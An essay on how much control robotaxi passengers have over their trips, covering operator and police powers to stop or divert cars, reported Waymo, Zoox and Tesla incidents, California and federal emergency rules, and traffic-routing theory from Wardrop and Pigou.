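Police forces have imagined doing more than stopping a car. In The Next Web's *Police can remotely drive your stolen Tesla into custody* (2018), Hans Schönfeld, an innovation officer with the Dutch police, describes officers asking the owner of a stolen car for permission and then having it drive itself to the station with the thief locked inside. The Marshall Project's *Driverless Cars Are Coming. What Does That Mean for Policing?* (2016) had discussed much the same possibility. Brussat's blog post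 ends with a nightmare scenario in which somebody enters a new itinerary and the car takes its passenger straight to jail.

Schönfeld's example is easy to accept because the owner consents and the person inside is a thief. A robotaxi belongs to the company that operates it, so the police would ask that company for permission, and the person inside would be its customer. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Waymo has already disabled a car and called the police about two teenage riders.

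Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* objects to letting the police control a car directly as well as read its data. One of its readers replied that a car able to stop for pedestrians would already stop for an officer standing in the road, so the police need nothing extra. That is a good answer for directing traffic, but a remote command would also let the police stop a car without an officer there for the passenger to see and ask why.

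Other scholars expect driverless cars to give people more freedom from the police. Woods (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-escalation*, argues that these cars could reduce traffic stops and the confrontations they lead to. A car that keeps to the speed limit and signals every turn gives an officer few excuses to pull it over. Joh, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Mean Cops Won't Have Excuses to Pull People Over*, expected richer people to get this benefit first, while poorer people kept their old cars and were policed as before. Robotaxis make that less certain because passengers only have to pay a fare, not buy a car.

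### Crawford on driving as a skill

The philosopher Matthew Crawford would object to a driverless car even if it always took its passenger where she asked. In *Why We Drive* (2020) he treats driving as a skilled activity in which people use their own judgement and answer for the risks they take. At a busy junction without lights, for example, drivers have to read one another's intentions and take turns giving way. Crawford connects this with self-government, because people who are used to working things out among themselves have less need for an authority to do it. He fears that when machines take over such tasks, people lose the skill and then need the machines more.

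Crawford values driving itself, so no privacy law or right to choose the route would satisfy him. His argument is therefore a poor reason to stop other people from taking robotaxis, but a much better reason not to ban human driving. Sparrow and Howard would answer that drivers who exercise this freedom put pedestrians at risk without their consent. Crawford can reply that a free society tolerates some risk of this kind, but that reply becomes harder to defend as the safer alternative, autonomous vehicles, improves.

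Crawford is also describing driving at its best. Commuters queuing on a ring road exercise very little judgement, and many would rather read. People who are blind have never had the freedom he wants to protect.

### A power that nobody uses

The complaint that companies or governments will divert passengers tends to get mixed up with the complaint that they can. A count of diversions could settle the first. If Waymo gave 26 million rides in a year and never sent anyone to the wrong place for its own purposes or those of the police, people who feared diversion would have had little to fear that year. That record would not satisfy people who object to companies or governments having the power to divert them.

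The philosopher Philip Pettit has given the fullest modern account of why an unused power might matter. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree, although on the usual view of freedom as the absence of interference, he is free as long as the master stays kind. Pettit defines freedom instead as non-domination. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. The slave has to keep the master happy, and that shapes his life even if the master never punishes him.

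An operator that can redirect a car can interfere with where the passenger goes, which is a choice she is in a position to make. Whether the operator dominates her depends on whether that interference is arbitrary, which for Pettit means that nothing forces the operator to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. A power to steer cars away from a burning building needn't be arbitrary if the law limits it to emergencies and passengers can challenge its misuse. But if a company could change any trip for any reason, its power would be arbitrary even if it treated passengers well.

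Critics can say that this argument would also make taxi passengers unfree, which nobody believes, since any taxi driver could lock the doors and drive his passenger into the desert. But a driver who did so would go to prison, and Pettit is concerned with interference that people can get away with. The law should therefore set out the permitted reasons for a diversion and require the operator to tell the passenger when one happens and why, keep a record that an outsider can inspect, and let her get out. Competition would also help, because a passenger who can choose between three operators and a good bus service has less reason to keep any one of them happy.

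This seems the best version of the objection, because it holds even if companies behave well. But it is an objection to unchecked power over the cars, not to the cars themselves.

### Passengers already give up the wheel

One reply is that taxi and bus passengers don't drive either. Bus passengers can't even choose the route, yet people think of buses as a way to get around rather than a form of oppression. Robotaxi passengers still choose their destination.

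Human drivers also abuse their powers. Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) sent researchers on taxi rides around Athens and found that drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way. In Boston, Ge, Knittel, MacKenzie and Zoepf (2016) found that Uber drivers cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names. They also found signs that drivers took women on longer and more expensive rides. The motives for doing this don't apply to software with a fixed fare, although a company could still write a policy that avoids poor districts.

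The reply is strongest for people who can't drive. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics estimated in 2018 that 25.5 million Americans had disabilities that made it difficult to travel outside the home. Many of them already depend on a relative being free or a driver being willing to take them. The US Justice Department sued Uber in September 2025, alleging that its drivers routinely refused passengers with service dogs. Uber disputed the allegation. Replacing those drivers with software could give a passenger with a guide dog more control over where she goes.

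The gain is limited because wheelchair users need a ramp, some passengers need a person to help them from the door to the car, and the service area may not include the hospital. The people who gain the most are also the most exposed to the operator's power, because someone who can't drive may lose her only way to work if her account is suspended. Giving passengers a right of appeal is a better response to this risk than keeping the cars from them.

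### What changes when a fleet replaces taxis

The taxi comparison leaves out that taxi drivers decide for themselves which trips to accept. Suppose ten drivers each have an independent 30 percent chance of refusing a trip to a certain neighbourhood at night. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.3^10, or about six in a million, so the passenger will almost certainly get a ride. If a fleet's policy excludes the neighbourhood, none of its cars will take the passenger there, however many the passenger tries.

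A single policy is easier to correct, however. Researchers had to order many rides to detect discrimination by Uber's drivers, and nobody could fix it by changing one rule. A regulator who found an unfair rule in a fleet's software could have it removed from every car, but only if someone outside the company could see the rule.

A passenger also has nobody in the car to persuade, as Noah found when his Waymo drove away from his house for 15 minutes. That is usually a nuisance, but it would matter far more if a government ordered taxis not to take people to a demonstration. If the taxis had human drivers, the government would need thousands of them to cooperate. Some would be going to the demonstration themselves, and others would ignore the order or warn their passengers. Software would carry out the order in every car at once, and only the few employees who received it would have a chance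 to refuse.

Fleets also keep a record of every trip, whereas a taxi driver who takes cash may not remember his passenger the next day. Uber keeps records of rides with human drivers too, so removing the driver didn't create this difference. But records let an operator use its other powers more precisely. Instead of closing a square to everyone, it could refuse only the people who went to last month's demonstration.

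### A dial instead of a wheel

Passengers who can't have a steering wheel might still be able to choose some of the car's settings. In *No Wheel but a Dial* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich asks who should decide how a self-driving car drives. He concludes that the existing arguments for letting passengers choose and for imposing one setting on everybody both fail. He then uses those arguments to work out what any good arrangement would have to achieve, and proposes a design for passenger settings meant to achieve it.

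Much of the earlier debate concerned crashes. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) contrasts a mandatory setting with an "ethical knob" that would let users decide how the car acts when it can't avoid harming someone. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child?* argues for choice by comparing passengers with patients. Doctors let a cancer patient decide whether to have chemotherapy, and by the same reasoning, engineers who make this decision for passengers practise "paternalism by design". The comparison fails because a passenger's choice, unlike the patient's, can injure or kill other people.

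Survey evidence suggests that people would set the knob to protect themselves and their families. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* describes earlier research in which 76 percent of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives in a crash. Asked to rate their willingness to buy one from 1 to 100, they gave a median of 19 to a car that would sacrifice them and 50 to one that would protect them and their families. If everyone bought cars that protect their occupants, everyone would be in more danger when crossing the road. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a third possibility, building cars with no such settings.

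A dial for everyday driving avoids the worst of this. A passenger with a neck injury might choose gentle braking, and one who is late might choose brisker acceleration. But the brisk setting shifts risk to cyclists who didn't choose it, so a regulator would have to require that every setting be safe enough for people outside the car. The permitted settings would then span a fairly narrow range and differ mostly in comfort. If a car on the brisk setting hits someone, a court may have to decide whether the passenger shares the blame. Two strangers sharing a ride might also want different settings.

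Each setting would also need its own evidence. If the car drove differently enough under five settings that each needed separate proof, the required 275 million miles without a death would rise to nearly 1.4 billion.

Himmelreich's dial concerns how the car drives, so it would return none of the five powers to the passenger. A similar control for routes could return one of them. Navigation apps already let drivers avoid tolls and motorways, and Lin suggests that passengers might tell their cars to avoid certain places. The recovering alcoholic could avoid the street with the bars, and the operator would lose a few minutes at most. Choosing a route puts less risk on strangers than choosing to drive faster, though residents might object if many passengers chose the same quiet street. The control would protect the passenger from an advertiser only if the operator couldn't override it without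 telling her.

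## Who can redirect, stop or refuse a driverless car today

Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* mention that a passenger can update her destination, pull the car over or cancel the trip. They do not mention a setting for avoiding particular streets.

A passenger can still influence the route by adding stops. Waymo allows up to four on a trip and charges a small fee for each. To go along the waterfront, for example, she could add a stop there and stay in the car. This won't help her avoid a particular street, because the software still picks the roads between stops. If she gets out, the car drives away and may take other passengers. Waymo keeps her itinerary for 30 minutes, and she has to press a button in the app to get a car back. A taxi driver would probably wait with the meter running and let her leave her shopping in the boot.

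### Ending a trip early

Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all let passengers end a trip before reaching the destination. The table is based on Waymo's *In-car features* and its public statements about its doors, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (September 2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026).

| | How a passenger ends the trip | What staff do | How she gets out in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | May call to check on her | Pulls the door handle twice |
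| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the screen, or a call to support | Confirm the request before the car pulls over | Pulls an emergency handle, if support tells her to or she can't reach support |
| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or a STOP button overhead | May call afterwards | Pulls the door lever all the way up |

In all three, the software chooses where to stop, so on a busy road the car may keep going for a while, as a taxi driver would when looking for a safe place.

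Zoox's system depends most on its staff. When a passenger asks to stop, an employee speaks to her before the car pulls over. This prevents a child from ending everyone's trip by touching the screen, but a passenger who wants to stop has to wait for the company to answer. The overhead emergency button also calls the company, not 911. If the car stops unexpectedly, Zoox tells passengers to stay inside until it instructs them to leave.

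The Cybercab's door lever comes closest to the emergency lever that SAE International mentions for cars without manual controls. If a passenger pulls it all the way up while the car is moving, the door opens and the car stops in its lane, without anyone else's approval. Tesla warns that using the lever when there is no immediate danger could cause a serious accident, and that at high speed the car may pull over instead of stopping at once. The lever mechanically releases only the door, so the software still has to brake the car.

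A control is also of little use to a passenger who doesn't know how it works. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* describes a group who said their Waymo had stopped on a highway and would not let them out. Waymo replied that the passengers had pressed "pull over", that the car had stopped at the side of a 30-mile-an-hour road with a pavement, and that pulling the handle twice would have opened the door. Both accounts may be partly true, since a passenger who pulls the handle once and finds the door still shut will reasonably conclude that she can't get out. A spoken instruction on how to open the door, played when the car stops, would help.

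### Cars that circled, sped up or got stuck

On 9 December 2024, Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant, was on his way to Phoenix's airport when his Waymo circled a car park eight times. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reports that a support agent told him through the car's speakers that she was trying to pull the car over but had no option to control it. She told him to use his app. Johns objected that the problem was between her and the car, not his phone.

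The passenger said the problem took five to seven minutes to solve. Waymo said the delay was just over five minutes, that its support team stopped the circling, and that a later software update addressed the fault, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles*. Once the circling stopped, the car took him to his destination.

Johns's ride is good evidence that a passenger and a support agent can both want a car to stop and have trouble stopping it. He lost very little time, though, and we can't infer a company's intentions from one software fault. A "pull over" button sends a request to the software, so it may not work when the software malfunctions. A separate system that could stop the car would protect passengers better, provided it didn't stop them in a dangerous place.

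The same weakness is more serious on a faster road. In May 2026, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade reached a construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco. Slade said it drove through the cones and then sped up, and the police followed it, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

Passengers can also get stuck in a car that won't move. Waymo has told riders that if a car can't continue, its roadside staff will reach them within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. During flooding in San Francisco in November 2026, a passenger whose Waymo had stopped in a traffic lane waited about 30 minutes for staff to move it remotely, according to the AI Incident Database. Waymo may keep this promise on an ordinary evening, but a flood strands many cars at once, as the power cut did, and passengers then have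 to wait their turn or walk.

### Strangers who hold the car in place

People on the street can stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, and some have used this to trap the passengers. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside for giving money to a robot. One of the passengers, Doug Fulop, said they called 911 and Waymo. The company told them it wouldn't direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man and the car drove off. The New York Times, whose article The Star ran as *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), saw a police report that supported Fulop's account.

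That May, two vandals attacked a Waymo for about ten minutes and shattered the windscreen while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. He couldn't sound the horn, and customer service didn't move the car, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*.

Waymo called Fulop's case rare, and it probably is. The company provided 15 million trips in 2025. If strangers had trapped passengers on 150 of them, far more than the press has reported, the risk would be one in 100,000 trips, or about once in 137 years for someone who took two rides a day. But the risk is likely to be higher late at night on certain streets, and Fulop said he would avoid Waymo at night unless it changed its policy.

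Other passengers in the same position felt safer without a driver. In 2024 two men blocked Amina Green's car on San Francisco's Mission Street and demanded her phone number, KQED reported. She said she felt like a sitting duck, but she still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing drivers who had watched videos while driving or made her uncomfortable. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo was surrounded by five men on e-bikes in Los Angeles, thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

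Giving passengers an override would be hard. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* points out that they might order the car to do something illegal. A frightened passenger might also order it to drive into someone who was only drunk or confused. The rule against driving at people traps a few passengers, but it protects every pedestrian. Waymo could at least let passengers sound the horn, which would endanger nobody, and let trained staff reverse the car slowly when the cameras show a clear road behind it.

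### What the operator can refuse

Operators refuse most trips silently, by limiting where passengers can ask to go. Tesla's app asks for a destination inside the service area on its map, so a passenger who lives outside that area can't request a ride home. Zoox also requires passengers to wait at a designated pick-up point. In California, regulators set the outer limits of service. The CPUC gave Waymo permission in August 2026 to serve San Diego, Sacramento and other places, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). Within those limits, the company decides where to offer rides.

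The map doesn't show the reason for a boundary. It looks the same whether an operator leaves out a poor district because its software can't handle the hills or because the district earns too little. A regulator could ask for the reason each time a company leaves a gap in the middle of its service area. Operators already decide where their cars can take people, so there is some evidence for fears that they will do so, but the map can't show whether they decide unfairly.

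Operators can also withdraw service inside the area they cover. Waymo says it may do so for safety, severe weather, a fault in its app, a public health issue or other reasons. Any transport company needs some freedom to stop running in a storm, but an open-ended list gives passengers no fixed standard for challenging a decision. Pettit, in his account of freedom, condemns unchecked power for this reason.

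Some companies refuse or end rides because of a passenger's age or seat belt use. Tesla doesn't allow children under 13 in the Cybercab, and the car might pull over or cancel the ride if it detects that someone is wearing a seat belt wrongly. Zoox may also end a ride over seat belts. Taxi drivers enforce similar rules, but they can see that a passenger has undone her belt for a moment to reach a dropped phone.

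Once a trip is under way, Waymo's remote staff can only advise the software, while Tesla's have sometimes driven the cars. The difference matters less for a passenger's freedom than for safety, because an operator can stop a car or change its destination without steering it.

There is much less evidence for the fear that operators will sell routes to advertisers. Noah's U-turn, Johns's circles and Slade's trip through the cones all look like faults. When Waymo explains why its cars reroute, it mentions busy intersections and missed turns, not advertisers. It also bases the fare on the most direct route and doesn't charge more if the car takes a longer one, so it pays for detours itself.

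Google received an American patent in 2014 for a system that would let a business offer customers free or discounted rides to its premises. The patent does not show that anyone has put the system into service. A customer who accepts such a ride also knows where she is going and why, unlike the passenger in Lin's doughnut example.

An operator might still sell routes, since passengers would rarely notice. A rule requiring operators to disclose any payment that affects routing would not burden companies that take no such payments.

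### What California officials can order

Police in San Francisco used to have no ordinary way to ticket a car with nobody in it. Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The company has to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 if the incident could have injured someone, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz. The department can use the notice as grounds to restrict or suspend a permit, although the notice itself is not a fine or a finding of guilt.

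Texas law makes the car's owner or the holder of its authorisation responsible for traffic offences. In Colorado, state representative Chad Clifford wants a clear way to ticket driverless cars. He told KUNC that no company should have more rights on the road than an individual driver.

A notice punishes a company after the event. To get a car out of a fire engine's way at the time, California requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds over a two-way link and to give them access to a manual override, according to the California DMV. Covington adds that each company's plan for emergency crews must explain how to remove a car from the road. These rules give a firefighter more direct control over a stalled robotaxi than its passenger has. That seems right, as long as the override works only for people with a reason to use it.

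The rules also let local emergency officials electronically mark out an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid, which is called emergency geofencing. A company that fails to comply may lose its permit, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The company has two minutes after receiving the officials' message to direct its fleet out. A car travelling at 20 miles per hour covers two-thirds of a mile in that time, so two minutes makes more sense as a deadline for sending the instruction than for getting every car out.

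Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. On the Fourth of July, crowds and traffic in San Francisco immobilised Waymos in travel lanes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transport secretary asking for a framework for major events, and said companies should have to prove they can keep people moving before they deploy their cars, Barmann reported. A car already boxed in by traffic cannot obey an order to leave, so officials would have to issue the order before the streets filled, when it is harder to call the situation an emergency.

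Emergency geofencing is the clearest case of a government power that critics of driverless cars predicted. One official can now clear a district of robotaxis, including those carrying passengers, by sending a message. But someone heading for a demonstration inside the area can still walk, drive or take a human-driven taxi, and Waymo has only about 4,000 cars nationwide. The power would be much more serious if most people travelled in driverless cars.

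The best time to limit it is before then. California ties the orders to public safety incidents and makes them temporary. Those are the right kinds of limit, but an official who dislikes a protest can usually describe it as a safety incident. A public log of every order, with its boundaries, duration and reason, would let a court or a newspaper check whether the order stayed within those limits.

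### What Congress might add

A federal bill would extend similar powers nationwide. Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July 2026 after NHTSA's letter about interference with emergency crews. It would require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and create federal "geofence notices" that could keep driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, with the same two-minute deadline. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars support emergency crews, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to Mondaq.

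Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a wildfire or a chemical spill, but it is also long enough to cover a weekend of protests. The bill therefore needs a log and a right of challenge at least as much as California's rules do.

In a letter of 22 July, the federal Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme with authority to override state laws and so avoid a patchwork of them. Depending on its wording, such a law might replace California's geofencing or leave it alone as a matter of local policing. A House committee has also advanced a large transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which includes a framework for driverless commercial vehicles. People who fear officials' power over driverless cars might welcome federal limits on what a state can order, but they would get less protection than they expected if Congress removed the state rules and left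 the operators' own powers untouched.

### A car without a brake pedal

American brake standards require a pedal. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for driverless cars that have no manual controls, and gave the public until 27 July to comment. The agency argues that a passenger who could reach a pedal might press it, accidentally or deliberately, and interfere with the software. The cars would still have to stop within the same distances as any other car, according to Mondaq.

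NHTSA would require onboard systems to control the brakes and would not permit a design in which only an outside signal could apply them. This would protect passengers if the car lost its connection, but an operator could still order a stop because the onboard software could carry it out.

Passengers would get a warning light visible from every seat, and NHTSA asked whether a phone notification might work better. A passenger could therefore learn that the brakes had a fault but have no way to apply them. None of the changes Mondaq lists would require a stop button.

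For most robotaxi passengers, the proposal would change less than it seems to. Waymo's cars have a steering wheel and pedals, but the company forbids riders to use them and its software doesn't let riders take over. Someone who bought a Cybercab would lose more. If its automation failed, they would have to call for help, whereas the owner of an ordinary car could drive it home.

The European Union already requires a way for passengers to stop the car, which NHTSA's proposal leaves to the companies. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, passengers must be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe stop, and to get out once it is stationary. The software still chooses how to stop, so European passengers can't brake the car themselves either. But a company can't drop the stop control from its next design, even if few people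 use it.

The UN's Regulation No. 157 offers less guidance, because it covers Level 3 cars, in which a driver can take over by steering or braking. A wider UN regulation on automated driving was still a draft at the start of 2026. The simplest improvement to NHTSA's proposal would be to copy the European requirement. All three American operators already offer a way to request a stop, so complying would cost them very little.

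### When the operator calls the police

Waymo has stopped cars with passengers inside and called the police about the passengers. In July 2026, two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, were allegedly drinking in a Waymo and firing toy water-bead guns out of its windows. The car stopped in a parking lot and stayed there until officers arrived with weapons drawn and a police dog, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Your Robotaxi Snitch on You?*.

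In the second, much more serious case, Waymo pulled over a car in San Francisco shortly before 4 am on 3 September after detecting what it called a violation of its terms of service involving a firearm. Police detained a boy and a girl and said they found a loaded assault-style rifle without a serial number, known as a "ghost gun". Most people would want a taxi driver to call the police about a loaded rifle, and it is hard to blame Waymo for doing the same.

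The San Mateo case is harder to judge. Firing anything from a car window can frighten people, and police said officers can mistake toy guns for real ones. But a taxi driver would probably have told two teenagers with toy guns to stop it or get out. Waymo's staff could have said the same through the speakers. Instead, a call to the police led to officers confronting the teenagers with weapons drawn.

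These stops are the best evidence for the fear that an operator can end a trip and hand its passengers to the police. Nothing in either report suggests the police ordered the stop. That matters because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and generally doesn't apply to a company that searches on its own initiative. If police began asking operators to look out for particular people, courts might treat the operators as agents of the police, but a passenger would first have to find out about the request.

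The cameras make such requests useful. Waymo says it may use them to check that passengers are following its rules, and that it doesn't record sound unless a passenger speaks to support. IBTimes UK reports that support staff may watch live video in urgent situations and that Waymo says it doesn't use facial recognition. Zoox's cabin camera records all the time. The cars also record what happens outside, and Bloomberg reported in 2023 that police in San Francisco and Arizona had used search warrants to get footage from Waymo.

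Passengers may have a harder time getting the footage than the police do. When Watson asked Waymo for video of the attack on his car, the company refused, saying he had no proper legal justification. Police had classed the attack as malicious mischief, and Barmann reports that they couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, whose car was damaged, wanted to press charges. A passenger who was the victim may not get the recording, even though Waymo can use its cameras to report a passenger. A right to footage of one's own trip, with other people's faces blurred, would partly correct this.

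None of these cases involves police taking remote control of a car, as Schönfeld imagined, or a government sending passengers away from a protest. A government that wanted to know who had attended a protest would find trip records more useful than control of the cars, and it could request them afterwards without passengers noticing. Operators could show how real that danger is by publishing how many requests for records and footage they receive, how many come with a warrant, and how many they refuse.

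## Whether routes should serve traffic as a whole

Some traffic researchers would change passengers' routes for everyone's benefit, whereas people who fear operators and the police mostly imagine them changing routes for their own purposes. When all drivers take the fastest road, it fills up, and their trips can take longer than if some of them had gone another way. Human drivers can ignore an instruction to take the slower road, but a driverless car would follow it. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) argues that such cars bring an old theoretical ideal within reach.

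### Wardrop's principles and Pigou's two roads

In 1952 the British researcher John Wardrop set out two principles by which traffic might divide between routes. Under the first, each traveller minimises her own journey time. Traffic then settles so that every route in use between two places takes equally long and nobody could save time by switching alone. Under the second, traffic divides so that the average journey time of all travellers is as short as possible, even if some of them could go faster by another road.

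The economist Arthur Pigou had already imagined a case in which the two patterns differ, in 1920, as *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) recounts. Put into minutes, one road always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of cars on it. If that share is x, the average journey in minutes is:

60(1 − x) + 60x × x = 60(1 − x + x²)

If drivers choose for themselves, they all take the second road, because it never takes longer than the first and is quicker unless everyone uses it. Everyone then needs 60 minutes. If the drivers split evenly between the roads, those on the first need 60 minutes and those on the second need 30. The average is then 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

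Nobody's trip is longer than before, but half the cars are on a road that takes twice as long as the one beside it. Any one driver on the slower road could save almost 30 minutes by switching, but if they all switched, everyone's trip would take 60 minutes again. The even split therefore lasts only if somebody enforces it or gives drivers a reason to accept it.

Drivers choose routes that are worse for the group because they consider their own travel time but not the delay they cause others. At the even split, one more driver on the second road spends 30 minutes there and delays each of the others on it slightly, by about 30 minutes in total. Her trip therefore adds about 60 minutes to the group's total travel time, the same as if she had taken the slow road.

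*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved a limit on this loss. If the delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, drivers who choose their own routes take at most 4/3 as long in total as they would under the best routing, however complicated the network. Pigou's example reaches this limit, since 60 is 4/3 of 45. The proof also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, which would not be true of a company with thousands of cars.

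Traffic on real roads slows little until they are nearly full, and then slows sharply. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) shows that for some delay curves of this kind, the loss from letting drivers choose their own routes has no upper limit. If Pigou's second road took 60x¹⁰ minutes, drivers choosing for themselves would still all use it and need 60 minutes. Keeping about 21 percent of them on the slow road would cut the average to 17 minutes.

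### How much time cities lose

These roads are invented, and the estimates for real ones are mostly lower. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) simulated the main roads of Boston, London and New York. For Boston they used 246 road segments, assumed that delays rise very steeply near capacity, and sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common. At 10,000 vehicles an hour, drivers who chose their own routes spent 30 percent more time traveling than they would have under the best routing. The largest increases were 24 percent for London and 28 percent for New York.

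These numbers measure how much longer trips take than necessary. People often misquote them as the share of time that drivers waste, which is lower. A trip that takes 30 percent longer than necessary wastes 23 percent of its total time. Each figure also describes trips between a single pair of places, at the traffic volume where the loss was greatest, whereas in a real rush hour thousands of different trips cross one another.

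*Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) modeled conditions closer to a real rush hour. The researchers used billions of mobile phone records to estimate where people drive on weekday mornings in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. Individual routing accounted for 15 to 30 percent of the minutes drivers lost to congestion, or 2.1 minutes per commuter in Lisbon and 2.6 in Rio. The model's travel times tended to be longer than those from an online map service. The researchers took this as a sign that actual drivers fall somewhere between Wardrop's two patterns, in which case perfect routing would save less time than they calculated.

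Other estimates are lower still. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) studied trips in Singapore, and *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) gives its estimate of the loss as 11 to 22 percent. That is probably too high, because the study compared the trips with a very optimistic estimate of the best possible traffic, as *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) notes. Hoffmann and colleagues found a loss of 1 percent in a model of Anaheim, California, and 4 percent in one of Sioux Falls, South Dakota.

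The loss also depends on how busy the roads are. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, the Sioux Falls model shows no loss below about 37,000 trips an hour, then some loss, which shrinks as traffic keeps growing. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes a similar pattern in Boston, London and New York. Drivers hardly delay each other on quiet roads, and on very crowded ones they spread out over every usable route without being told to. A planner can save the most time when traffic is between these extremes.

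The best evidence comes from a trial on actual streets. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how Google changed the routes its Maps app recommended in ten large American cities over six months. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 road segments that were often congested. On some days the app recommended alternatives that avoided these segments and took about as long, and on other days it worked as usual. Under 2 percent of trips got a different recommendation.

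Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the chosen segments. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, they rose by about 0.35 percent, or 0.5 percent at the busiest times. The 0.35 percent increase saves about six seconds on a 30-minute drive. Google was reporting on its own product, and a bolder intervention might have achieved more. But the company got a measurable improvement without sending anyone on a much longer route, and drivers could still ignore the advice.

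### How many cars a planner would need

A planner can lower the average travel time of all drivers without controlling every car. In Pigou's example, it could do this by routing only some of the cars, while the other drivers take whichever road is faster.

| Share of cars controlled | Minutes on the fast road | Average minutes | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |
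| 10% | 54 | 54.6 | 36% |
| 25% | 45 | 48.75 | 75% |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 100% |

A planner that controls a tenth of the cars achieves more than a third of the benefit. But all of that benefit goes to people in the other cars, who save six minutes each, while the planner's own passengers still take an hour. A company that voluntarily routed its cars this way would be making its competitors' rides faster.

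In other networks a small fleet achieves nothing. If the slow road took 40 minutes instead of 60, two thirds of drivers would choose the other road, and both would take 40 minutes. A planner with a tenth of the cars could put them all on the slow road, but other drivers would take their places on the other road, and nobody would save any time. The planner would need more than a third of the cars to improve anything. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of traffic at a bottleneck, where total costs fall only when the controlled share reaches certain thresholds. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) works out when adding public-spirited cars helps, makes no difference or makes traffic worse.

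Waymo's 4,000 cars are far too few for their routes to affect traffic as a whole. For now, a navigation app has much more influence over a city's traffic than any robotaxi fleet, even though drivers can ignore its directions.

A large operator that cared only about its own passengers would still do some good, because its cars delay each other. If one company ran every car in Pigou's example, it would split them evenly between the two roads. *When Competition Helps* (2025) considers several planners, each choosing the best routes for its own cars given what the others do. If two companies each ran half the cars, the even split would not last, because either could shorten its own passengers' average trip by moving more of them to the fast road. Each would end up with two thirds of its cars there, and the average trip would take about 47 minutes, two minutes longer than with one company. That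 seems a small delay to accept for giving passengers a second company to turn to.

The routes also have to be calculated while passengers wait. In *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing*, Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) gave their program ten seconds to do this on road networks from Prague, London, New York and Sydney. A neural network first picked out the road segments likely to matter for the requested trips, and a conventional solver then assigned the routes. Of the methods they compared, theirs came closest to matching the results of a 30-second calculation on the full network. But their method treats each batch of trips separately and doesn't update its estimates as traffic changes.

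### Who takes the slow road

Hoffmann and colleagues think people in free societies would abandon a system that made some of them slower for the benefit of others. They propose that drivers take turns on the slower routes. In their example, three drivers who each take 5 minutes could average 4 if two of them took 3 minutes and the third took 6. If a different driver takes the 6-minute route each day, each driver averages 4 minutes over three days.

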